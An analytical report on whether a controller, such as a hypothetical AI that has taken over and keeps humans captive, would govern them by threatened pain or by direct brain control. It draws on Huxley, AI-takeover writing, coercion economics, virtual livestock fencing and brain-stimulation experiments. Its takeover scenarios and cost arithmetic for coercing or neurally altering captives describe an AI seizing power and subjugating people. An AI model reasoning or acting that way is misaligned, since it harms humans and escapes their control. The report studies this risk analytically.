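# Controlling captive humans through the brain instead of through pain

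## The question: would a controller need pain?

Jailers, slaveholders and police states have mostly secured obedience through pain-based coercion, which means threatening pain and sometimes inflicting it. The alternative, at least in principle, is direct control, which means changing a captive's brain with electrodes, drugs, surgery or altered genes until the captive complies without any threat. Writers on advanced AI have renewed interest in the choice between the two, because an AI far more powerful than people might one day keep humans alive and want something from them. No AI holds people captive today, so the evidence has to come from laboratory animals, psychiatric patients, prisoners and economic theory.

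### Huxley's forecast

The idea that rulers would give up pain for something more efficient predates the worry about AI. On 21 October 1949 Aldous Huxley, the author of *Brave New World* (1932), wrote to George Orwell about Orwell's new novel, *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Huxley praised the book but doubted that a policy of "the boot-on-the-face" could go on indefinitely. He predicted that within a generation the world's rulers would find infant conditioning and "narco-hypnosis", or hypnosis with the help of barbiturates, more efficient than "clubs and prisons". He believed these sedatives made even the most stubborn people suggestible. Open Culture's *Aldous Huxley to George Orwell* gives the full text of the letter.

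Huxley's only reason was efficiency; he did not expect rulers to grow kinder. He wrote that rulers can satisfy their lust for power just as fully with people who have come to love their servitude as with people flogged into obedience, so a ruler who switches methods loses nothing and saves trouble. This forecast only covers rulers who use pain as a means to something else. Huxley read Orwell's ruling party as sadists, and a ruler who wants the pain for its own sake has no use for an easier substitute.

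Orwell's state is one of fiction's clearest examples of rule by pain. The novelist Margaret Atwood, introducing an edition of *Brave New World*, calls its Ministry of Love a "torture palace". Huxley (1958), in *Brave New World Revisited*, described it as a society that relies almost entirely on punishment and the fear of punishment. In Huxley's own World State, punishment is rare and mild. The government standardises people genetically, conditions them as infants, and gives them soma, a drug that keeps them happy in their servitude. Soma acts as a stimulant, a narcotic and a hallucinogen. In his Berkeley lecture *The Ultimate Revolution* (1962), Huxley conceded that a single drug was unlikely to have all these effects, but he thought several drugs between them could already produce almost all of them.

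Huxley had psychological and political arguments for the efficiency of control without pain, but very little evidence about its cost, on which his forecast rests. By 1958 he was arguing that punishment stops a behaviour for a while without reducing the tendency behind it, and that its side effects may be as unwelcome as the behaviour itself. By 1962 he was also arguing that lasting rule needs some measure of consent, citing a remark he attributed to the Austrian statesman Metternich, that you can do everything with bayonets except sit on them. When someone at the lecture asked whether biological control would be affordable, Huxley pointed to asylums, where tranquillisers seemed to need far fewer staff than straitjackets and manacles. He guessed that drugs might likewise be cheaper than security forces and concentration camps, but said he didn't know.

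Huxley told the Berkeley audience that terror would never disappear altogether. He thought the Soviet Union of the 1950s rewarded its scientists and engineers but still ruled the people at the bottom mainly by punishment. He also quoted hypnotists who found about a fifth of people very easy to hypnotise and roughly another fifth almost impossible. If those figures are anywhere near right, a ruler who relied on suggestion would still need another way to control the people it failed to reach, and the obvious one is to threaten them.

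### An AI in the controller's place

Huxley had human rulers in mind, and he saw much merit in an argument that they could not keep such a system going forever. The argument came from *The Next Million Years*, a book by the physicist Sir Charles Darwin. A domesticated species is tamed by another species, but humans can only try to tame each other. The people at the top have to stay untamed because they need some freedom of mind to make decisions, and sooner or later they run wild. Huxley said there would be no other species to tame humans until an invasion from Mars.

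An AI would be like another species in that it could manage people from outside, without leaving a human elite unconditioned at the top. In this report, "the controller" means any agent in this position, whether or not it is an AI, and "kept humans" means the people it holds, who have no practical way to leave.

Putting an AI in charge also complicates Huxley's argument that terror is inefficient. That argument depends partly on the ruler's weakness, since a ruler who relies on force has to pay soldiers and may face revolt from a population that never consents. An AI with tireless machines for guards and no revolt to fear could threaten people using far fewer resources than Stalin needed. But it would presumably also understand the brain far better than anyone did in 1962, so direct control would take fewer resources too. It isn't obvious which method would see the larger reduction, and we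 can't settle that from Huxley's letter.

Many writers on AI risk expect that no humans would be kept. In *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence indifferent to people would find something more efficient for almost any purpose. Ryan Greenblatt is less sure. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he guesses that if misaligned AIs took over, human extinction would be about 25% likely and about half of the people now living would die. An AI might keep people if, for instance, it had a stake in what they produce, as in the economic model in Thompson's *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

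Suppose some humans are kept captive. Whether the controller would choose direct brain control is a separate question from how that control would affect their suffering. The choice depends on the resources it requires, how reliable it is, and what the controller wants from people. A heavily sedated worker, for example, may be perfectly obedient but useless. The effect on suffering depends on what the altered person feels, which the controller may not care about at all.

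In *Brave New World*, people controlled without pain are also happy, because happiness is the instrument of control. Farmed animals show that this isn't always so. Yudkowsky and Soares point out, in the same If Anyone Builds It supplement, that breeders have produced hens that lay faster and meat birds with breasts so large that some cannot walk. The breeders got what they wanted without threats, by changing the birds, and the birds were no better off. If an AI did want humans for some odd purpose, Yudkowsky and Soares think people would probably end up in farms too, perhaps as clones of whoever suited the purpose best.

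### Methods that act on the brain

Direct control covers less than Huxley's list. Infant conditioning, propaganda and rewards all work through the senses and through learning, much as schools and advertising do. Direct control skips that route and changes the brain itself, or the genes that build it. The methods fall into a few families:

- Stimulation: a current from an implanted electrode switches a drive on or off. Huxley described an experiment on chickens that carried electrodes in their brains and radio receivers weighing less than an ounce. At the press of a button a sleepy bird would get up and rush about, or a hen would sit as if on eggs.
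- Drugs: soma is the fictional case, and barbiturates and tranquillisers were the real ones Huxley knew. A drug generally works only while it is in the body, so the controller has to keep up the supply.
- Removal of capacities: surgery, gene editing or selective breeding takes away the ability to resist, or the ability to have certain feelings. The change is usually permanent and needs no upkeep. In 1958 Huxley ruled out genetic standardisation for practical purposes, because humans would go on "breeding at random" for a long time to come. That obstacle would matter much less to a controller that already decided who had children.

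An electrode or a drug changes a person who already exists, whereas selective breeding replaces one generation with another that is easier to manage. Even if breeding worked perfectly, a controller would need some other method to govern the people alive when it began.

### Removed, hidden or degraded

Whether any of this reduces suffering depends on what counts as suffering, which includes more than pain. The International Association for the Study of Pain defines pain as "an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience" that goes with real or possible damage to the body, or that feels as if it does. Raja, Carr and colleagues (2020) explain this wording, which deliberately includes both sensation and emotion, in *The Revised IASP definition of pain*. Raja says in Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Definition of Pain Updated for First Time in Four Decades* that pain "is not just a sensation or symptom".

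It is more useful to separate the two parts of that definition when thinking about control. Pain can then mean the sensation, and suffering any state that feels bad to the person in it, including fear, craving and despair. This simplifies the medicine, but the distinction matters because a controller could stop causing pain entirely and still leave people terrified or desperate for the next dose.

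With suffering in this wide sense, direct control could turn out in three ways.

Controlling people through the brain might remove their suffering. The neurologist Grey Walter told Huxley about asylum patients with uncontrollable depression who had electrodes in their brains and a battery in their pockets. When a patient felt too bad, he pressed a button, the corners of his mouth went up, and he seemed cheerful. If the patients felt the way they looked, their misery had lifted. But the story is second-hand, Huxley did not know how long the effect lasted, and in this account Walter's evidence was mostly the patients' faces.

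A controller might only hide the suffering, so that the bad feeling continues after its outward signs have stopped. In a laboratory in Los Angeles, Huxley watched rats that could press a bar to stimulate their own brains. Those with an electrode in what he called the pleasure centre pressed it 18,000 times a day. Others had the electrode about halfway between the pleasure centre and the pain centre. These rats would look at the bar for a long time, press it and back away, but they always came back and pressed it again. Huxley admitted that he was reading human feelings into a rat, but the case is a useful warning, because wanting a thing and enjoying it depend on partly separate brain circuits. Anyone who only counted presses would have concluded that the animal was willing. The hesitation was the only clue that something was wrong, and if a controller could remove that too, an observer would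 have no way to tell.

Or the suffering might give way to a degraded existence, a life with little suffering but without other things people think make a life good, such as agency, understanding or real attachments. In one ending of AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025, for example, an AI kills humanity and later keeps bioengineered human-like creatures that are "to humans what corgis are to wolves". They sit in office-like rooms all day, look at readouts of what is going on and excitedly approve of everything. Nothing in the scenario suggests that they suffer.

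People disagree about how bad that would be. A commenter on *Living with AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, imagines an AI-run Eden that meets every need but takes away agency, desire and striving. The commenter says a utilitarian might still rate it highly, but wonders why a simulation of happy agents wouldn't do just as well. In the Redwood Research notes, Greenblatt counts it as a kind of death if an AI "rewires everyone's brain to be highly approving of it", although he thinks this is unlikely.

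One person can also experience more than one of these outcomes. Someone on a drug like soma might be content for most of the day and miserable whenever the supply was late, with little agency throughout.

### Threatened pain and delivered pain

Direct control can only be judged against what it replaces, and pain-based coercion varies greatly in how much it hurts. In *Beyond Freedom and Dignity* (1971), the psychologist B. F. Skinner treated two examples as the same kind of control. A slave driver whips a slave who stops working, and the slave escapes the whip by starting again. A teacher threatens students with corporal punishment or failure until they pay attention. The slave has experienced delivered pain, meaning pain that someone actually inflicts, while the students may go the whole year facing only the threat of it.

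If everyone believes a threat and obeys, the controller never has to inflict pain. The subjects might still live in constant fear, which is also suffering, so a count of beatings could make a harmful regime look harmless. How much suffering direct control would prevent therefore depends on the form of coercion it replaces. Replacing daily torture with an electrode could spare people an enormous amount of pain, but replacing a threat that the controller almost never carries out would spare them very little, and any benefit would have to come from ending the fear.

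## How threatened pain secures obedience, and when changing motives is cheaper

Pain-based coercion works when disobeying looks worse to a captive than obeying. How well a controller can tell obedience from disobedience largely determines how much pain the controller has to threaten and how much captives end up feeling.

### The arithmetic of a threat

Suppose obeying burdens a captive by an amount c, which includes effort, boredom and anything else unpleasant about the task. The controller catches disobedience with probability p and mistakenly punishes an obedient captive with probability q. A punishment hurts by an amount D, in the same units as c.

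A captive who obeys can expect to lose c + qD, which is the cost of the task plus the occasional undeserved punishment. A captive who disobeys can expect to lose pD. Obeying is at least as good as disobeying when c + qD is no larger than pD, which rearranges to:

D ≥ c/(p − q)

An obedient captive suffers D with probability q, so the delivered pain per obedient captive is at least qc/(p − q).

If, for illustration, c is 10, p is 0.5 and q is 0.05, the threatened punishment must be at least about 22.2, and the delivered pain is about 1.1. Since everyone obeys, all of that pain falls on obedient people.

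Mistakes cause the captives a lot of pain. If q rises to 0.25, the controller has to threaten 40 and delivers 10 on average, which is as bad for the captives as the task itself. As q approaches p, the necessary threat grows without limit, because obeying barely lowers the chance of punishment.

If the controller never punishes the innocent (q = 0), it delivers no pain, even if it catches only half of those who disobey (p = 0.5), but it must still threaten 20. If monitoring is perfect and it also catches every offence, the necessary threat falls to 10. The threat must stay above zero as long as the captive loses something by obeying.

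*Costly Rewards and Punishments* (Xu Lee, 2019) derives the same threshold in a more general model, where the controller can use rewards as well as punishments and both cost something to provide. In this model, threats are attractive because a reward has to be given nearly every time someone obeys, whereas a punishment is carried out only when something goes wrong. With the numbers above, an equally effective reward would also have to be about 22.2, and the controller would give it 95% of the time, for an average of about 21.1 per captive. Threats would be cheaper as long as punishing cost the controller less than 19 times as much per unit as rewarding.

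This advantage is greatest over people who can't leave. In Xu Lee's model, people can refuse the arrangement, so punishment alone works only if refusing is even worse. With these numbers, refusing would have to be worse than a loss of about 11.1. The controller doesn't need to offer captive humans anything to stay.

A threat also has to be believable. Punishing someone takes effort and doesn't undo the offence, so a punisher who hasn't committed in advance may be tempted to let it go. In Xu Lee's model of parents and children, a parent who once fails to carry out a threat loses all credibility, so punishing is worthwhile only if the child's future good behaviour is worth more than the trouble. Very harsh threats aren't believable because they are too burdensome to carry out. A machine that punished automatically and with almost no effort could credibly make harsher threats than a parent can.

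The calculation so far leaves out fear. Suppose, again for illustration, that living under a threat causes daily dread equal to a tenth of the threatened pain. In the first example the dread comes to 2.2, twice the delivered pain. Perfect monitoring removes all of the delivered pain but still leaves dread of 2.0. Real fear may not be proportional to the threat. Someone who is certain that obedience will keep them safe might rarely think about the punishment, while someone who has seen it carried out once might think about little else.

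The model sets a minimum for D but no maximum, which is a further problem when q is zero. A controller that never makes mistakes, and whose captives never disobey, could threaten ten times as much pain as it needs to and never inflict any. If dread stayed at a tenth of the threat, it would rise from 2.0 to 20.

### Livestock under a threat

Farmers already manage some cattle and sheep in roughly this way, using virtual fences that have no posts or wire. Each animal wears a collar that tracks its position by satellite and plays a warning tone when it reaches the boundary. The tone stops if the animal turns back, but if it keeps going, the collar gives it an electric shock. The tone is the threat and the shock is the pain. The collar logs both, so researchers can see how often a tone leads to a shock.

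In *Stress Indicators in Dairy Cows adapting to Virtual Fencing*, Fuchs, Stachowicz and colleagues (2024) kept ten dairy cows behind virtual boundaries and ten behind ordinary electric fences for eight weeks. In the first week, the virtually fenced cows received about one shock for every five warnings. By the fourth week the rate had fallen to three shocks per hundred warnings, and by the eighth week there were no shocks, although the cows still set off warnings. Over the whole trial, each cow heard between 37 and 225 warnings and received between 3 and 11 shocks. The most shocks any cow received in one day was eight, on the first day.

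Other trials found similar learning. The heifers in *Tech-Savvy Beef Cattle?* learned to heed the sound alone within about 48 hours. In *Is Virtual Fencing an Effective Way of Enclosing Cattle?*, a longer study of Angus cows, the ratio of shocks to warnings also fell over time. The simple model leaves out this learning because it assumes that captives already know the rules. Cows have to learn the rules by being shocked, but a controller could tell them to human captives, who might then need far fewer demonstrations, provided they believed what they heard.

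The threat has to stay in place, though. In *Controlling Within-Field Sheep Movement Using Virtual Fencing*, sheep responded to the warning sound alone after two days, but on the first day without the virtual fence, they crossed the old line after only 30 minutes. They had learned to respond to the warning but had not formed a lasting habit of staying on their side. If people behave the same way, a controller that relies on threats must keep paying for monitoring for as long as it wants obedience.

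Some animals learn more slowly than others. In a comparison published by the American Society of Animal Science (2026), Angus-Hereford cows needed more shocks to learn the fence than Rarámuri Criollo cows did. In a German trial reported in *Supporting rotational grazing systems with virtual fencing* (Grinnell, Hamidi and colleagues, 2025), the virtually fenced heifers escaped on the second day, when the team removed a wire fence backing up the virtual one. The collars in that trial gave at most three shocks before treating an animal as escaped and switching off until it came back. In a welfare review, the Australian Department of Agriculture asks that operators be able to identify and remove animals that fail to learn or keep pushing through. A controller with no such rule could indefinitely go on hurting people who couldn't or wouldn't learn.

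In the model, the controller also inflicts more pain when captives differ in how hard they find the task. Suppose one captive in ten finds it twice as hard, so that the burden of obeying is 20 instead of 10. A threat of 22.2 is too weak to make these captives obey. The controller catches them half the time, so each suffers about 11.1 on average, and the average pain across the whole group rises from 1.1 to about 2.1 per captive. The controller could double the threat so that everyone obeys, but then wrongful punishments would hurt twice as much and the average would be 2.2. The milder threat concentrates the pain on the captives who find obedience hardest.

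Threats can also frighten animals away from things they are allowed to do. *Tech-Savvy Beef Cattle?* describes an earlier trial in which a virtual fence separated the same cattle from some feed. Over eight tests, they became unwilling to approach the feed at all. Fuchs and colleagues cite a study in which sheep that had received many shocks relative to their contacts with the fence avoided the boundary altogether and so never learned how it worked. A controller that wanted its captives to explore or experiment would lose output this way.

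The two trials that measured stress hormones found no significant difference between virtually fenced animals and the comparison group. Fuchs and colleagues measured cortisol in milk, and Grinnell and colleagues measured its breakdown products in dung. But the comparison animals lived behind electric wire, which also controls them by the threat of a shock. The trials are decent evidence that a collar is no more stressful than an electric fence. They don't show how much stress either threat causes a cow compared with no threat, and they show even less about a person, who can think about the punishment at night.

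Little empirical evidence supports any particular upper limit on shock strength, according to the Tasmanian Institute of Agriculture's *Behavioural response of dairy cows to different shock energies*, a project that tested four strengths in September 2025.

### Who gets hurt, and at what work

Economists have used models of this kind to explain why masters beat some workers and not others. Chwe (1990), in *Why Were Workers Whipped?*, argues that threatening pain can be rational, and that the pain falls on people who are poor in the sense that they have bad alternatives. Chwe suggests this is why employers in the industrial revolution beat child labourers but not adults. An adult with somewhere else to go will leave a master who hurts them, unless the master makes up for it.

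Chwe took the worker's alternatives as given, but Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011), in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, let the employer make them worse. The employer buys "guns", meaning armed guards, confiscated identity papers and courts that favor the employer. Each unit lowers what the worker would get by running away. The employer, who sees the result but not the effort behind it, then offers a contract that pays for success and punishes failure.

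Coercion raises effort in this model, and the two reinforce each other. A worker who tries harder succeeds more often, so the employer has to pay out more often, and this makes it more valuable to hold wages down by force. Several results follow:

- Workers with worse alternatives work harder and face more coercion.
- A coerced worker is worse off with a more productive employer, who has more to gain from coercion.
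- Coercion always lowers the combined welfare of worker and employer, because it is a costly way of taking things from one and giving them to the other.

Chwe's model usually gives the opposite result on overall efficiency, because the employer in it can't change the worker's alternatives. This disagreement matters more for judging historical slavery than for predicting what a controller would do, since a controller that doesn't care about its captives won't be deterred by their losses.

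As guns get cheaper in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, workers' effort rises past the point where the extra output justifies the burden on them, and it eventually approaches the most a person can give. This seems to be the most worrying result for captive humans, because an AI with tireless guards might be able to coerce them at very little expense. The model also assumes that punishment costs the employer nothing, which is generous for a plantation but perhaps realistic for a machine.

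Acemoglu and Wolitzky note that in their model, as in the standard ones, no one would be punished if monitoring were perfect. They take the punishments we see in coercive relationships as a sign that masters couldn't observe effort directly. This supports the idea that a better-informed controller would inflict less pain. But masters may also have hurt people out of cruelty or to make an example of them, and Chwe's own paper discusses the dangers of rational-choice modelling.

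Pain also suits some kinds of work better than others. *Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective* (Fenoaltea, 1984) divides work into effort-intensive tasks, such as hauling, and care-intensive tasks, such as tending vines. Threats can make people haul faster, but they are bad at making people careful. This is partly because fear and anger raise arousal, which helps physical work up to a point but tends to hinder mental work. Fenoaltea cites an estimate that only 20 to 25% of soldiers under attack fire their rifles, though military historians have since disputed it.

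A careless or resentful worker can also do a lot of damage. Fenoaltea estimates that in 1860 an American slave worked with about $200 of assets vulnerable to mistreatment, roughly a quarter of the price of an average slave. A Roman vineyard owner had much more to lose, because a slave who cost about 2,000 sesterces could look after five iugera (about three acres) of vineyard, on which the improvements alone had cost around 10,000.

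The historical pattern broadly fits this account. In the silver mines of late colonial Potosí, unfree workers carried and ground the ore while free workers did the skilled cutting at the seam. In the American South after abolition, turpentine farms were the last place outside the prison gangs to use pain as an incentive. Where slaves did careful work, as in the placer gold mines of the Colombian Chocó, owners freed them at high rates, which Fenoaltea interprets as rewards replacing pain.

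Acemoglu and Wolitzky offer another explanation for the same pattern. In their model, a worker who becomes more valuable to the current master faces more coercion, so the worker has a reason not to learn the job well and may even have a reason to sabotage the equipment. Careful work depends on the kind of skill that coerced people have an incentive to hide. A controller that could see exactly what each captive was able to do would avoid much of the problem if Acemoglu and Wolitzky are right, but not if Fenoaltea is right that fear makes people worse at careful work.

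### Guilt and inspiration

So far the controller has changed only the consequences of the captive's choices, but it could also change the captive's motives. In the basic model, there are two simple ways to do this. The controller could make obeying less unpleasant, which lowers c, or make disobeying feel bad in itself, whether or not anyone finds out. If that inner penalty is G, the necessary threat falls to (c − G)/(p − q).

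With the earlier numbers, the controller could either cut c from 10 to 2 or add an inner penalty of 8. Either change lowers the necessary threat from 22.2 to 4.4 and the delivered pain to about 0.2. The captives behave identically in both cases, so nobody could tell from their obedience which treatment they had received. But those who find the task easier now lose about 2.2 per round of obedience, while those who are afraid of their own conscience still lose about 10.2.

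In *Motivational investments and financial incentives*, Ghatak and Wahhaj (2025) study a similar choice in ordinary employment. An employer pays a bonus for success and can also spend money on the worker's motivation. Investing in "guilt" makes it more painful for the worker to fall short of a social norm for effort. Investing in "inspiration" makes effort less burdensome. Both investments get more work out of people for the same bonus, but guilt lowers the worker's welfare and inspiration raises it.

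Workers with good alternatives have some protection. If a worker is close to quitting, an employer who adds guilt has to raise the bonus to compensate. As the worker's alternatives improve, the employer uses less guilt. Workers with no prospect of quitting lack this protection, so when guilt becomes easier to induce, the employer uses more of it and also cuts the bonus.

In Ghatak and Wahhaj's model, workers can always quit and get at least zero, and employers always pay something. A captive has neither guarantee, so we can model one by dropping the right to quit and setting the bonus to zero. If the norm for effort is 0.8 and the strength of guilt is 3, the captive supplies effort of 0.6, three quarters of the norm, for no reward, and ends up with a welfare of −0.24. Most of that loss comes from the effort, and the rest comes from guilt about not doing more.

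Inspiration can't do this in Ghatak and Wahhaj's model, because it multiplies the effect of a reward and has no effect without one. To get the same effort of 0.6 from an inspired worker, an employer could pay a bonus of 0.4 and set the strength of inspiration at 1.5, which would leave the worker with a welfare of +0.12. These numbers are illustrative, and the result depends on their choice of equations. Inspiration strong enough to make the work enjoyable in itself would need no bonus, but their equations don't include that possibility.

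Ghatak and Wahhaj take no position on which kind of investment an employer would choose, since that depends on the available methods and their costs. Their theory therefore doesn't predict that a controller would use guilt on a captive with no outside option, only that the captive's bargaining position wouldn't prevent it. If brain stimulation that made work pleasant happened to be cheaper than stimulation that made idleness unbearable, the controller would have reason to use the pleasant kind, which would be better for the captives.

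The evidence for the employment model is suggestive at best. Ghatak and Wahhaj use a survey of management practices in 20 countries to test whether firms with better-educated workers, who presumably have better alternatives, monitor less and reward more when unemployment is low. With a strict definition of low unemployment, the pattern is clear for four of the five practices, but with a looser definition it mostly can't be distinguished from noise. They also discuss Amazon, where a survey of US warehouse workers found that 41% felt pressure to work faster most or all of the time. Workers said in 2021 that the company had reprimanded them less when it was struggling to hire. This fits the theory, but Amazon could also fire people, so the example doesn't isolate the effect of guilt.

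### When direct control costs less

A controller choosing between threats and direct control would compare the cost of each. The following figures are invented to show how the comparison works, and no historical evidence establishes their actual values.

| Illustrative cost per captive per day | Direct control | Threats |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up of 1,000, spread over 1,000 days | 1 | 0 |
| Upkeep | 1 | 0 |
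| Monitoring | 0 | 4 |
| Output lost because the brain is altered | 3 | 0 |
| Care lost because the captive is afraid or resentful | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 5 | 6 |

Direct control is slightly cheaper here. If the altered captives are a little duller than expected and lost output rises from 3 to 5, direct control costs 7 and threats become cheaper. The two methods cost the same when lost output is 4.

The daily cost of direct control also depends on the length of captivity. Over 100 days, a set-up cost of 1,000 adds 10 a day, which makes direct control far too expensive. Over 500 days it adds 2 a day, and the two methods cost the same. Over 1,000 days it adds 1 a day, and over 10,000 days, or about 27 years, it adds 0.1, bringing the total for direct control to 4.1 a day. Direct control therefore looks best for people the controller means to keep for a long time, which is also when it would affect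 their lives most.

Better technology could favor either method. If monitoring fell from 4 to 1, the total for threats would be 3, well below the total for direct control. If the controller learned to alter a brain without dulling it, lost output would fall to zero and the total for direct control would be only 2.

The kind of work also affects both columns. For simple hauling, Fenoaltea's argument suggests that threats lose very little care, so their total might be nearer 4. For delicate work, the lost care could be much more than 2, but a clumsy drug or implant would probably also reduce output more, since careful work needs a clear head. Direct control may therefore be no better than threats for such work, and the controller might do better by paying people or not using people for that job. If the controller has no stake in what people produce, unlike the self-interested AI ruler in Thompson's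 model, lost output wouldn't count and heavy sedation might have the lowest total.

A controller could also combine the methods. Lowering c partway reduces the threat the controller needs, and a small remaining threat secures obedience from people whose motives didn't change enough. Huxley's World State combines them this way.

The table includes suffering only where it reduces output. The controller would have a reason to reduce captives' fear if it made them work worse, and to increase it if it made them work better.

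### Moving every outcome upwards

A more hopeful argument starts from the fact that obedience depends only on differences between outcomes. If the threatened punishment in the first example is 24, slightly more than the minimum, a captive can expect −11.2 from obeying and −12 from disobeying, so obeying is better by 0.8. Adding 15 to every possible outcome raises these to 3.8 and 3. The captive still obeys because the difference is still 0.8, but both expected results are now above zero. Proposals for lives motivated by degrees of pleasure instead of pain rely on the same reasoning.

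In reinforcement learning, a computer program learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999) which changes to the rewards are guaranteed to leave the program's best policy unchanged. Adding a constant to every reward is a simple example. If the program runs forever and gives each step γ times the weight of the step before, where γ is less than 1, then adding k to every reward adds k/(1 − γ) to the total for every policy, so their ranking stays the same.

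This only works if the bonus arrives at every step whatever the captive does, the captive cares about the total of all rewards and counts each unit equally, and the captive's choices don't affect how long the process lasts. If the choices do affect its length, a constant bonus changes behaviour, because each extra step is now worth more. A captive whose days were each worth −11.2 would have a reason to want the process to end, but would want it to continue if they were each worth 3.8. A controller that wanted captives to live long without spending resources on preventing suicide might therefore have a selfish reason to raise every reward.

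A living brain may not meet these conditions. If a constant bonus fades as the brain adapts to it, the controller has to keep increasing it or the captive drifts back to where they started. People also judge outcomes against what they expect. In Xu Lee's example, sharing an office is no punishment to a worker who expected bad conditions, but a worker who expected good ones may feel punished when the employer doesn't provide free smoothies. A captive who is used to 3.8 might experience a 3 as a painful loss, even though 3 is positive.

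The brain's range of feeling is also limited. If there is a ceiling on how good anything can feel, pushing every outcome towards it shrinks the differences in feeling that produce obedience. Each extra unit of good feeling may matter less to someone who already has plenty. Chwe's result about bad alternatives relies on a similar assumption, that people are averse to risk. For such people, adding the same gain to every outcome can change how much a given punishment matters.

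The brain also may not have a single scale of pleasure and pain to shift. Pain triggers reflexes, grabs attention and speeds up some kinds of learning in ways that a slightly smaller pleasure may not. How much someone wants a thing can also differ from how much they like it, so making everything feel more pleasant might change how strongly they are drawn to each option. The captive might become happier but less obedient, or might keep obeying without feeling any better.

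In principle, the shift could let a controller get the same behaviour without misery. But even if it worked perfectly, it would not make captives more obedient. If improving everyone's experience takes any resources at all, a controller that only wants obedience has no reason to do it, unless happier captives also live longer or work more carefully.

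## Steering behaviour by stimulating the brain

In the 1920s the Swiss physiologist Walter Hess began putting wires into cats' brains. He found that stimulating different spots could make the cats angry, hungry or sleepy (Horgan, 2005, *The Forgotten Era of Brain Chips*). Researchers have since used electrodes to steer rats, monkeys, bulls, pigeons and occasionally people. The current can reward an animal for what it has just done, or create a false sensation that the animal has learned to treat as a signal. It can also force or block a movement, or switch on a state such as hunger or fear. Any of these can make an animal go where the operator wants, but they probably feel very different to the animal.

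### Rats that work for a current

James Olds, a researcher at McGill University, discovered the reward effect by accident. He was giving brief electrical pulses to the brain of a rat in an open field when he noticed that it kept returning to where it had received the last one, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *James Olds* (1999). Olds and Milner reported in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (1954) that rats would work to stimulate themselves. Olds and Milner never confirmed the position of the first electrode's tip, though *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* mentions an X-ray that suggested it was in or near the septal area, deep in the forebrain.

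Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, mapped the effect by letting rats press a pedal that sent a pulse of current to their own brains. Without current, a rat pressed the pedal about 25 times in the first hour and five times an hour or less after that. With the electrode at a rewarding site, it pressed at least 200 times an hour, and up to 7,000 at the best sites. At a punishing site, it pressed two or three times and then stopped. In one early test of 76 electrodes, rats sought the current at 36 sites, avoided it at 11, and were indifferent at the rest. Olds also found places in the middle of the hypothalamus, a region that regulates basic needs, where a stronger current could make rats press less. He thought the current had spread to punishing cells mixed in with the rewarding ones, which would explain the hesitant rats that Huxley saw in Los Angeles.

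To measure how strongly rats wanted brain stimulation, Olds put a pedal that delivered it at each end of a box and an electrified grid in between. Each pedal worked only three times before the rat had to cross the grid to the other one, and the shock to its feet got steadily worse. Well-fed rats endured far more pain for the stimulation than rats that hadn't eaten for 24 hours endured for food.

Some rats never seemed to get enough stimulation. One with an electrode in the hypothalamus pressed the lever more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate. But a rat with an electrode in the septal area pressed about 1,000 times a day, whether it had access to the lever for one hour or all 24.

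Some rats will also give up food and water for brain stimulation. Rossi and Stutz (1978), in *The self-deprivation phenomenon*, gave 16 hungry or thirsty rats a choice between two levers, one for stimulation and one for food or water. Eight rats almost completely neglected the food, and the same eight neglected the water. Seven of these eight, but none of the others, had electrodes squarely in the medial forebrain bundle, a tract of nerve fibres central to the reward effect.

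Rossi and Stutz then replayed each rat's own pattern of pulses without the rat having to press for it, while only the food or water lever worked. The rats pressed for food and water about as much as usual, so the current hadn't taken away their hunger or thirst. They had presumably been just as hungry during the original test but preferred the current.

Cheap brain stimulation doesn't by itself give a controller a reason to prefer reward to punishment. In the earlier arithmetic, threats were cheaper unless punishing cost at least 19 times as much per unit as rewarding. Once an electrode is in place, a pulse of reward costs almost nothing. If punishing and rewarding originally cost the same, and the electrode cut the cost of rewarding to a hundredth, rewards would become cheaper than threats. But an electrode can also reach sites where rats avoid stimulation. If it cut the cost of punishing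 by the same factor, the ratio wouldn't change and threats would still be cheaper.

### Rats on a remote control

In *Rat navigation guided by remote control* (2002), Talwar, Xu, Hawley and their colleagues used reward to steer rats from a distance. *Intelligence-Augmented Rat Cyborgs in Maze Solving* describes the method. One electrode goes into the medial forebrain bundle, and others go into the parts of the cortex that register touch on the left and right whiskers. A pulse on one side makes the rat feel as if its whiskers have brushed against something. In training, the rat learns to turn left or right in response, and a pulse to the medial forebrain bundle rewards each correct turn. The reward pulse also serves as the signal to keep going.

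An operator up to 500 metres away could send the rats through pipes and mazes, Genome Biology reported in 2002. Scientific American's *Researchers Guide Rats by Remote Control* reported that the rats also went over piles of collapsed concrete and into brightly lit open spaces, which rats instinctively avoid.

None of this required pain. The method works like the virtual fence in the last section, but with a touch instead of the tone and a reward instead of the shock. Talwar told Clarke, in *Here come the Ratbots*, that the rats had normal lifespans and behaved like any other rats when they weren't wearing their backpacks.

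The results from the bright arenas are harder to interpret, because the reward might have removed the rats' fear or only outweighed it. Olds's rats crossed the grid even though the shocks presumably still hurt, so a guided rat could well keep going while frightened.

Guided rats also need monitoring, because the operator has to see the rat turn the right way before rewarding it. The invented cost table in the last section assumed that direct control needed no monitoring. That could be true of a permanent change to someone's motives, but not of this method.

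Other researchers have guided animals through fear, which still threatens the animal even without a whip or a collar. *Progresses of animal robots*, a 2022 review, lists the amygdala and the periaqueductal gray, two regions involved in fear and defence, among the sites researchers have used in rats. A 2023 paper in the Journal of Bionic Engineering describes using fear to regulate how pigeons move.

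### Delgado's bull

The most famous demonstration of brain control took place on a ranch near Córdoba, Spain, in 1963 or 1964. José Delgado, a physiologist at Yale, stood in front of a charging bull and pressed a button on a radio transmitter, and the bull stopped a few metres away. According to Discover's *The Man Who Fought a Bull With Mind Control*, Delgado thought the current had partly forced the bull to stop and turn, and partly inhibited its aggression. Critics, including the neurophysiologist Elliot Valenstein, argued that the current had only disrupted the bull's movement.

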